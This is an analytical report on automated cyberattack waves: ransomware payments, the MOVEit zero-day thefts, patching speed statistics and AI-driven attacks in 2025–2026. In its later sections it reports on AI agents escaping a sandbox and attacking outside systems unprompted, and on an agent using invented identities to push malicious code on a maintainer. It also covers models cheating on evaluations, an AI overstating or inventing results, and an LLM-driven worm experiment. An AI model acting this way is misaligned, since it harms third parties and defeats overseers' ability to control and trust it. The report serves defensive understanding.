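The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low, according to Chainalysis's latest full-year figures, published in February 2026. The shares in the table come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| Year | Share of victims who paid | Total payments | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
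| 2023 | 72.2% | $1.1 billion | Not available |
| 2024 | 63.8% | $892 million | $12,738 |
| 2025 | 28.8% | About $820 million so far | $59,565 |

Chainalysis revises its totals upwards as it identifies more payments. Its first total for 2025 was almost the same as its first total for 2024, $813 million, and the company expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million. The share of victims known to have paid in 2025 may also rise as more payments are identified. If attacks rose by half while the share who paid fell from 63.8% to 28.8%, about a third fewer victims paid. Gangs' income stayed nearly constant because the victims who did pay paid more.

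The percentage of victims who pay depends heavily on which victims are counted. About 25% paid in the Dutch cases up to the start of 2023, while Chainalysis's figure for the same period was above 70%. The rise in claimed attacks is also uncertain. Gangs mainly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so more refusals lengthen the list even if the number of break-ins stays the same. If the number of victims stayed constant and the share who paid fell from 64% to 29%, the number of names on leak pages would nearly double, which is more than the rise Chainalysis recorded.

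The company attributes the fall in payments to better incident response, pressure from regulators, and police action that broke large gangs into smaller ones with worse malware. Better backups could also have contributed, but the totals don't show how much of the fall each cause explains.

Ransom payments are also a small part of the harm. The Record puts the economic damage from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at more than $2.5 billion, three times the known ransom payments to all gangs that year. The wave therefore counts as not absorbed. At Colonial and at Change, MFA on one more login would have blocked the route the attackers used, and organisations that keep working backups rarely pay for a decryption key. The controls work where firms apply them everywhere, but gangs can still attack the firms and logins that lack them.

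## Mass exploitation before a patch exists

Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare each lacked a control that would have blocked the intruder's way in. In May 2023, however, the ransomware gang Clop used a zero-day to steal files from organisations whether or not they had installed every available patch. It then threatened to publish the files, which backups could not prevent.

### The MOVEit thefts

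Organisations use MOVEit Transfer, made by the American company Progress Software, to exchange files that are too large or too sensitive for email, such as payroll records. One organisation puts a file on a MOVEit server and another collects it, so the server has to accept connections from outside. According to Cybersecurity Dive, certifications from auditors and governments had made the product popular with organisations that hold sensitive data.

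GRC Solutions dates the attack to 27 May 2023, the Saturday of a holiday weekend in the United States. Progress discovered the flaw the next day and had released a patch by 31 May. The time to exploit was therefore about minus four days, and even customers who installed the patch within minutes had been exposed for that long.

About 2,500 MOVEit servers were open to the internet on 31 May, according to the security company Rapid7 (2023). Slammer had infected thirty times as many machines. But many of the MOVEit servers held files that belonged to others. The thefts affected more than 2,500 organisations and may have exposed the personal data of nearly 90 million people, according to NCC Group, another security company.

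Brett Callow of the security firm Emsisoft told TechTarget that 1,690 of the 2,098 victims known by then (81%) had lost data through a third party. The payroll company Zellis exposed data from British Airways, the BBC and Aer Lingus. Patching every BBC computer would not have protected the payroll records that Zellis held. Through another supplier, PBI Research Services, Clop obtained data on 4.75 million people from just three clients (eDiscovery Today, 2023).

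The patches against Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry protected the companies that had installed them. The MOVEit thefts were different in kind as far as patching is concerned, because a mass attack succeeded against fully patched targets. They happened two years before the AI-driven attacks of 2025.

Clop had already exploited a zero-day in another file-transfer product, GoAnywhere, earlier in 2023. In 2025 someone claiming to belong to Clop exploited one in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for accounting and other administration. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat researchers, dates the first confirmed attacks to 9 August, weeks before a patch was available. The extortion emails arrived in late September, so some victims had about seven weeks to notice the theft themselves.

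### VPN gateways and firewalls

A virtual private network (VPN) gateway lets staff connect to their company's network from home. Like a firewall, it sits between the internet and the internal network, so attackers can reach it from anywhere. An intruder who controls one can read passwords that pass through it unencrypted. Many of these devices run their maker's own operating system, which does not support EDR software, so the intruder can often remain there undetected.

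In 2025 a group Mandiant calls UNC5221 and Google links to China used two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Customers who patched promptly after the first attack were exposed again to the second. The group kept its malware in the device's memory, so it left few traces on disk, and sent its commands through legitimate online services to get past network filters.

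Patching a device does not remove an intruder who is already on it. Mandiant found that attackers using Brickstorm, a backdoor designed for this kind of equipment, stayed in a victim's network for 393 days on average. Many companies keep their logs for 90 days, so they would have lost the record of an average break-in about 300 days before discovering the intruder.

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, 14 of them in devices at the edge of a network. They consider 14 an undercount because such devices are hard to monitor. Just over half of the zero-days they could attribute to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security products.

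### How Mandiant calculates the time to exploit

Mandiant averages the time to exploit across many flaws. If attackers exploited one flaw 40 days before its patch, another 10 days before, a third 2 days after and a fourth 20 days after, the average would be −7 days, even though half of the attacks came after the patch.

SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* puts the average time to exploit a vulnerability at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 for 2021 and 2022, and five for 2023. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives 44 days for 2020 and early 2021. Help Net Security reports that the average fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025.

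The method explains part of that fall. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), Mandiant's study of 2018 and 2019, examined 60 flaws that attackers had used, or that had entered the public register of flaws, in that period. One dated from 2010, and the first known attack on it came in 2019. A nine-year delay adds about 55 days to an average over 60 flaws. The dates suggest that the 63-day average comes from this set, and if so, that one flaw could account for most of it.

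The figure for 2023 covers only flaws published that year, so it excludes such cases. Attackers have also had less time to make late attacks on recent flaws. If someone first attacks a flaw from 2025 in 2028, the average for 2025 will rise.

The share of exploited flaws that attackers used before a patch existed is a steadier measure. It was 58% in the 2018–19 study, 61 to 62% in the next studies, and 70% in 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. This increase is real but much less dramatic, and it may partly reflect better detection. Google's yearly count of zero-days shows no steady rise, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

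Of the 138 exploited flaws in the 2023 figures, attackers used 97 before a patch existed. They first attacked 12% of the other 41 within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. A firm that installed every patch within a week would have been ahead of the first attack on about 29 of the 138 flaws, and patching within a day would have raised that to about 36.

### How fast organisations patch

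CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Researchers now often use it to measure patching speed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

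The security company Qualys, which supplied some of Verizon's data, counts each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it there, unchanged from earlier years. Both medians can be true. If a firm patches 95 of its 100 servers within a week and the last five after six weeks, the typical server is patched within a week, but the firm has not fully fixed the flaw until day 42.

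In Abbasi's figures for 2025, 35% of affected machines still had a flaw four weeks after CISA listed it, up from 27% in 2024, and about 9% had no fix expected soon. The four weeks are counted from CISA's listing, not from the patch's release, so attackers were already using these flaws when the count began.

Abbasi reports that Qualys's customers fixed a larger share of cases within four weeks in 2025 than at the start of the four-year study, but their workload grew much faster than their speed of repair. They had 68.7 million cases to fix at the start and 527.3 million in 2025. The number still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million, but the open share fell from 45% to 35%. Some of the growth in workload may come from Qualys gaining customers, but Verizon also found that the median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier. Qualys sells tools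 that automate patching, so it has an interest in the conclusion that people cannot keep up.

Suppose that half of the machines with a flaw are patched by day 30 and attacks begin on day 5. The answer to how many are still exposed depends on the shape of the patching curve. If owners patch at a constant rate, so that the same fraction of the remaining machines is fixed each day, the share still open after *t* days is

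S(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/30)

On day 5 this gives (1/2)^(1/6), or 89%. The table applies the same formula to Mandiant's averages and to a faster group that patches half its machines within a week.

| First attack | Still exposed if half are patched by day 30 | Still exposed if half are patched by day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch (2018–19) | 23% | 0.2% |
| 32 days after (2021–22) | 48% | 4% |
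| 5 days after (2023) | 89% | 61% |
| 7 days before (2025) | 100% | 100% |

When attacks began a month after the patch, faster patching cut the share of exposed machines from about half to 4%. It still leaves most machines exposed when attacks begin on day 5. Owners would have to patch half of the machines in the first day and a half to get the exposed share below 10% by day 5.

Real patching curves are steeper at the start. runZero quotes Verizon's finding that organisations at their best fix 30 to 40% of cases in the first week. Rescorla's 2002 figure was 23% of servers. If 35% were fixed in the first week at an even pace, 75% would still be open on day 5.

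### What helps before there is a patch

The most general measure is to expose fewer services to the internet. Woods and Seymour's review ranked it first among the controls they compared. The Hacker News' *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall* (2026) reported that in November 2026 attackers used flaws known as PHP2Shell to take full control of 25 systems running Palo Alto Networks' firewall software. They got in through the pages that administrators use to manage the firewall, which few outsiders need to open. Cyber Essentials tells firms to block these pages from the internet unless they have a documented need. A MOVEit server is harder to hide because outsiders need to reach it, but a firm that exchanges files with only a few partners can accept connections from those partners alone.

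Segmentation would have done little against Clop, which took the files from the server it broke into. It matters more when attackers first break into a VPN gateway, because they then need a route to the machines behind it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends strictly isolating internet-facing web application servers. Cyber Essentials, the Essential Eight and the CIS minimum for all enterprises still do not include segmentation.

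Keeping less data would have limited the MOVEit thefts. If a server deletes each file once the recipient has collected it, a thief finds only the files still waiting for collection. A company can't patch its payroll provider's server, but it can send the provider fewer records and ask it to delete old ones. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data. CIS's minimum includes limits on how long to keep data, but the five controls of Cyber Essentials and Australia's eight do not.

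Only a product's maker can remove the flaw itself. The MOVEit flaw allowed SQL injection, in which a program inserts a visitor's text into a database command and the database carries out part of that text as an instruction. Programmers have known for more than twenty years that sending the text separately from the command prevents this. Charrier and colleagues found similar basic errors in many of the security and networking products that attackers exploited in 2025.

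The decline in attacks on browsers shows that better engineering can help, although Charrier and her colleagues warn that attackers may also have become better at hiding. Google credited safer software development for the overall drop in zero-days in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but the total rose again in 2025. Safer development cannot be on a baseline list for customers, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require it of manufacturers from December 2027.

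Governments can also shorten the deadline for patching. US federal agencies used to have 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems open to the internet and about two weeks to fix flaws on CISA's list, according to Automox, a company that sells patching software. CISA (2026) replaced both rules with a directive issued on 10 June. Agencies now have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and can put off the less dangerous ones. In the three-day cases, they must also check whether an attacker has already broken in, because a patch would not reveal that.

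CyberScoop (2026) reported that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. The directive binds only federal agencies. The baseline for ordinary British firms remains the 14 days allowed by Cyber Essentials.

### Old flaws and flaws that nobody attacks

Mandiant's averages count each flaw once, by the date of its first known attack, regardless of the number of victims. They therefore do not show when most victims were hit. At least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint Server before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more exploited it afterwards. A company that patched immediately was protected from the later three groups but had already been exposed to the earlier ones.

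Many attackers don't need a zero-day. *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways* (Jones, 2026) describes attackers who broke into unpatched gateways and in some cases installed malware that destroys data. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. In Verizon's data, more than two thirds of breaches did not begin with an exploited flaw.

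Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) found that in 2023, for the second time in three years, more mass compromises came from zero-days than from flaws that already had a patch. No identifiable control has since reduced the harm, so this wave counts as not absorbed.

However, attackers never use most published flaws. The public register held more than 351,000 flaws by May 2026, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Mandiant counted 138 new flaws that attackers used in 2023. At that rate, they would have used about 3,700 from the register's start in 1999 through 2025, or about 1% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, but a firm that treats every flaw as an emergency will spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody is attacking.

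## AI-driven attacks recorded in 2025 and 2026

Attackers leave most published flaws alone, partly because turning a flaw into a break-in takes skilled labour. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to do some of that labour. These systems are large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can write code. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and choose its next step without waiting for a person.

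The evidence on AI-driven attacks comes from investigations of real break-ins, tests on simulated networks, and searches for unknown flaws in widely used software. Investigators see only part of what happened in a real break-in, while testers see nearly everything but choose how well the target is defended.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American AI company, found that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

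Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen logins and sorted the stolen data. The operators stepped in to approve the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen logins inside a network, and the choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its busiest it made several requests per second, faster than any human operator could.

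Two timelines in Anthropic's account allow a rough check on that estimate. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an exploit, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Claude accounted for 86 to 99% of the working time in both examples. These percentages leave out the time people spent building the system and picking targets, and the operator's few minutes included the decision to attack.

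Claude also slowed the group down by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For example, it claimed to have obtained logins that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools that anyone can download, and the code it wrote itself mostly connected those tools to Claude.

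Outsiders have little evidence for assessing these claims. Anthropic names no victims and lists no network addresses or file traces that other defenders could look for in their own records. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so the estimate of 80 to 90% leaves out any work the group did elsewhere. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the disclosure a significant development and the case one of the first of its kind. It says that a state-sponsored group was probably responsible and that autonomous attacks "remain largely aspirational".

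Anthropic does not say whether the victims had installed their patches or used MFA, so nobody outside the investigation can tell which baseline control they lacked. Its worked example starts with a flaw in a system reachable from outside, but Anthropic does not say whether a patch existed. Once inside, Claude collected logins stored on internal systems and tested them on other systems. The baseline lists included tight limits on what each account could open, which would have restricted this stage even if the first flaw was unknown.

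### Criminals who use AI

Criminals had used Claude in a less automated way a few months earlier. In a case Anthropic identified in June 2025, the attacker started with compromised VPN connections into companies' networks and directed the AI throughout.

One person working in much the same way broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. According to CSIS, the operator used Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers and to revise exploits faster, but still directed every stage. CSIS considers this case more representative than the espionage campaign. CSIS does not say how the operator got in, so the missing control is unknown here too.

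On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig described JADEPUFFER as the first ransomware attack it had seen an AI agent run from beginning to end. According to the consultancy Eraneos's summary of Sysdig's findings, the agent got in through a known flaw in an internet-facing server that ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It collected logins, moved to a database server that the victim used in its daily business, stole the data and encrypted it. When one login sequence failed, the agent had a corrected version working within seconds. Ransomware gangs have mostly used paid workers for this work.

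Each stage of JADEPUFFER exploited a gap in basic security controls. Known flaws normally have patches, and if only staff needed the server, a firewall could have hidden it from everyone else. Stricter account limits might have kept the agent out of the database. A backup the agent could not reach would have allowed the data to be restored, but would not have made it secret again. Eraneos reports one victim and does not estimate the damage.

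Other criminals use AI to write malware or messages, with mixed results. The ransomware group FunkSec acknowledged that it wrote parts of its code with AI. According to CSIS, the ransomware programs FunkLocker and RALord share the same encryption mistakes because both came from templates generated by the same AI tool. A subscription to another such tool costs as little as $300, but an unskilled buyer often cannot recognise the errors in its output. CSIS, following the security company CrowdStrike, expects groups with moderate resources to gain most, because they can check the code but previously lacked staff.

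AI has had a clearer effect on phishing. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones. More convincing emails bring more people to fake login pages, but they do not change which login methods resist phishing.

North Korean IT workers have used AI to get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names. They use AI to alter photographs and disguise their faces in video interviews, and coding assistants help one person hold three or four jobs. Most baseline controls do not address this scheme. Patching and MFA are irrelevant because the employer issues the account and the second login factor. Least privilege limits what such an employee can steal, but only identity checks at hiring can keep the person out, and the short lists of baseline controls do not include them.

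Counts of AI-assisted attacks are rising, though they are hard to interpret. CSIS quotes CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, and notes that most used existing methods. Because the figure is based on the type of attacker, it can rise when an established gang starts using a chatbot, even if the gang attacks no more often. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 and one under the espionage report of November 2025. The later report surveys misuse generally, so the difference between the two numbers does not measure growth.

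### Agents that attacked outsiders without orders

In 2026, AI agents that companies and testers were running for their own purposes also attacked outside systems without being told to. Eraneos describes the "Smiley Face Hack", in which an agent with a limited set of tasks escaped a sandboxed research environment, chose an online platform's public systems as a target, and began to break in. This is apparently the event that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models.

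Eraneos sees "autonomous intent" in the agent's behaviour, but acknowledges that others explain it as a side effect of training models to reach goals. OpenAI writes that the incident exposed weaknesses, and that it then imposed strict controls on training and testing. For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, it added monitoring of every session in which the model uses tools, staff who can stop the work, and tests that a model must pass before employees may use it widely. The controls OpenAI lacked were therefore isolation and supervision. Neither source explains which weakness the agent used at the platform.

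The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, caused a similar incident and published more about it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security exercise in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against harmful hacking, which ordinary users cannot do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

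Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a single line of activity.

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, putting malicious code into software that other people install, as the attackers behind NotPetya did with M.E.Doc. It proposed a change to a public open-source project and used several invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. Another person, who suspected the code, opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the attack had failed only narrowly, because people were alert.

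The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI blames open internet access and the lack of live monitoring. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in correctly configured runs.

The targets defended themselves with careful human review of outside code, which is not one of the five Cyber Essentials controls. For the testers, the baseline firewall advice mainly covers blocking connections from outside, but here the danger came from inside. AISI has since begun building finer limits on outgoing traffic into its simulated networks.

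Anthropic also disclosed incidents during security tests of its models. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. It kept that rating in the system card for its later model Mythos 5.1.

Tests of newer models give conflicting results on whether the problem is shrinking. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of its tests and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In September 2026, however, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be correct, because a model can respect a stated boundary in one test and still choose a forbidden route in another.

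### Tests on simulated company networks

AISI's best-known test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The table gives later results, which AISI and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported within weeks.

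| Model | When reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | End of April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, as AISI later reported it | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons between models. For a model that finishes in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 65%. For one that finishes in 6 of 10, it is about 26 to 88%. The table shows that several models could finish by May, but it does not reliably rank them.

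In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed it before, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Neither network had defenders or defensive software such as EDR, and models were not penalized for triggering alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. It advised companies to keep to the basics, including regular updates, access controls, secure settings and logging, and referred them to Cyber Essentials.

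AISI also measures the length of tasks that models can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, under a fixed limit on how much text the model could process. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

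Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. They solved almost all of the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure the maximum length of task they could handle. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and many of the task times are expert guesses, so AISI treats the rate as uncertain. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a completed task does not always demonstrate the skill it was meant to test.

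Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have followed some months behind closed models. In July 2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. AISI warned against using this result to predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Anthropic was able to cut off the espionage group, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user who misuses a downloaded copy.

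AISI said in April and May that it was building networks with active defences. In July it still described its networks as undefended, and no title on its blog up to 26 October 2026 refers to a result for a defended one. In the closest exercise to such a test, AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems, including a wrong setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because staff guided the search, it does not show whether an agent could break into the platform alone.

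OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives indirect evidence of how the model might perform against defended networks. In short exercises run by the security company Irregular, the model succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks. Its weakest result was in evading detection, where it succeeded 52% of the time. AISI's tests do not measure this skill because their networks are undefended.

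### A worm driven by a language model

All the worms from Code Red to NotPetya carried a fixed set of attack methods. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine it reaches. The researchers tested it on an isolated network in June 2026 and withheld many details of its design.

The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so no AI company could switch it off. The test network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. The researchers gave each machine at least one known weakness, such as an unpatched flaw, a default password or a bad setting. The unpatched flaws included the one that EternalBlue exploits. Each of the 15 trials started from one infected machine and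 ran for seven days with no human help.

| Stage | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained administrator rights | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm started a new copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues give the second share as 73.8% of the network, and Eraneos repeats the figure. However, 23.1 machines are 70% of the network's 33. They are 73.8% of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

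Single attempts succeeded 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable method but wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this by trying again from other infected machines. If all machines had been equally hard to compromise, four attempts on each would have compromised 1 − 0.56⁴, or 90%, of them. But 30% were still uncompromised after a week, so some machines must have been much harder than others. The worm was most successful at gaining extra rights on machines it had already entered (72%) and least successful with web applications, Windows rights and stolen logins (34 to 49%).

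The worm was also slow. On average it reached five generations of copies in seven days, and the number of infected machines grew at a steady pace at first, whereas Code Red's grew exponentially. In the main trials, the researchers ran the worm's language model on their own shared processors, which probably made it faster than a real outbreak would be. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a newly infected machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

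Three further machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The researchers gave the worm public information about the flaws, including exploit instructions, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The worm did not find any unknown flaws, but it showed that a modest model can use a flaw within weeks of its publication.

The researchers deliberately left baseline controls out of the test network. No machine had antivirus software, an active firewall or intrusion detection, whereas a real network would mix weak machines with well-protected ones. Patches and better settings would have closed the weaknesses that the researchers planted. The trials therefore measured how well the worm exploits missing basic controls, and cannot show how far it would get in a company that had applied them. The researchers also left out features that would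 hide the worm, because they wanted to demonstrate the threat without building a usable weapon.

Guan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with AI and worms, in which Cohen and colleagues wrote a message that spread between AI email assistants. It spread by getting each assistant to pass it on rather than by breaking into computers.

### Unknown flaws in widely used software

According to CSIS, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser during Anthropic's tests, and identified thousands of unknown flaws of high or critical severity. That is far more than the 90 zero-days that Google counted in real attacks in 2025, but the model found its flaws in testing, not in attacks. When tested on building exploits, it produced a working one 72.4% of the time.

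Expert reviewers had missed some of the flaws for decades. Eraneos mentions a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. It also mentions a group of Linux flaws about 20 years old.

The security company XBOW independently tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. It found that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. XBOW called the model a major advance but also saw limits.

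By September, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical". OpenAI defines this as the ability to find flaws and build working exploits in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and supervised it only for safety and validation. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 it had adapted the attack to the official release. In a second test, it took 12 hours to gain higher privileges on a protected operating system it could already access.

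Outside tests found some limits to these results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems (38%), against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own browser test used different targets and gave the model different resources, so it does not directly contradict Irregular's findings. Anthropic wrote in the autumn that it had yet to see "novel offensive capability" in Mythos 5.1, even though the model had its best cyber results so far.

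Known flaws in the training data can also inflate scores. Astra scored 100% on a set of 41 older flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used another from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws published after the model's training data ended. While working on that set, Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported.

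Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and shared it with selected companies under Project Glasswing. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* lists similar programmes at Google and at OpenAI, which calls its programme Daybreak. By the autumn, Anthropic was selling Mythos 5.1 to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with filters that limit its performance on security tasks to about that of an older model.

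The first head start was short. AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and found the two comparable. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more help from the person using it. Companies outside Glasswing could therefore use such a model to look for vulnerabilities in their own software, but attackers could use one too.

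The number of fixes shipped is unclear. CSIS reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws but does not say how many were patched. OpenAI had Astra write reports and propose patches for the flaws from its browser and operating system tests, and sent the findings to the maintainers. OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system because some systems might still be unpatched.

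## The waves compared, and whether AI differs in kind or in degree

The earlier automation waves ended in very different ways, and some have not ended at all.

| Wave | What attackers automated | Baseline control of the day | In use? | What reduced the harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email worms, to 2004 | Mailing copies to a victim's contacts | Virus protection | Often, but it missed new worms | Probably filtering by mail providers | Absorbed by an outside control, on thin evidence |
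| Worms against servers, 2001–2003 | The whole break-in | Patches, and a firewall against Slammer | Often only after an attack | No cause that anyone can trace | Not absorbed |
| Worms against Windows PCs, 2003–2004 | The whole break-in | Firewall and patches | Available, often not switched on | Firewall on by default, automatic updates | Absorbed once default-on |
| Conficker and WannaCry | Spread within and between networks | Patches and firewall | Late in many large organisations | Blocking or registering web addresses | Contained by an outside control |
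| NotPetya | Stealing logins and reusing them | Limits on administrator accounts | Partly | No identifiable control | Not absorbed |
| Spam botnets | Sending mail from hijacked PCs | Patches and virus protection on the PCs | Not on the infected PCs | Mail filters, pressure on banks, seizures | Outside controls, in unknown shares |
| Floods from hijacked devices | Guessing factory passwords, flooding websites | Changing default passwords | Rarely, and impossible on some devices | Traffic filtering | Absorbed only for filtered sites |
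| Credential stuffing | Trying leaked passwords on other sites | A different password for each account | Rarely | Login challenges at large providers | Absorbed there by default, not elsewhere |
| Exploit kits | Infecting visitors to websites | Patches | Slowly, until updates became silent | Silent updates | Absorbed once default-on |
| Ransomware as a service | Supply of malware, logins and payment handling | Patches, backups, later MFA | With gaps | Backups cut payments, police broke up gangs | Not absorbed |
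| Mass exploitation before a patch | Theft from every exposed server | Patches | No patch existed | No identifiable control | Not absorbed |

In none of the waves did people apply an existing control widely enough to absorb the attack. The security advice was usually sound, and insurance claims from certified British firms suggest that firms that followed it fared better. But each time, enough people ignored it to keep the attack worthwhile for attackers.

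The waves that ended did so mostly because a few companies made security decisions for millions of users. Microsoft turned on a firewall by default, Google updated browsers without asking, and large mail and login providers blocked attacks before their customers saw them. The firewall and the patches already existed, but users no longer had to remember to enable or install them.

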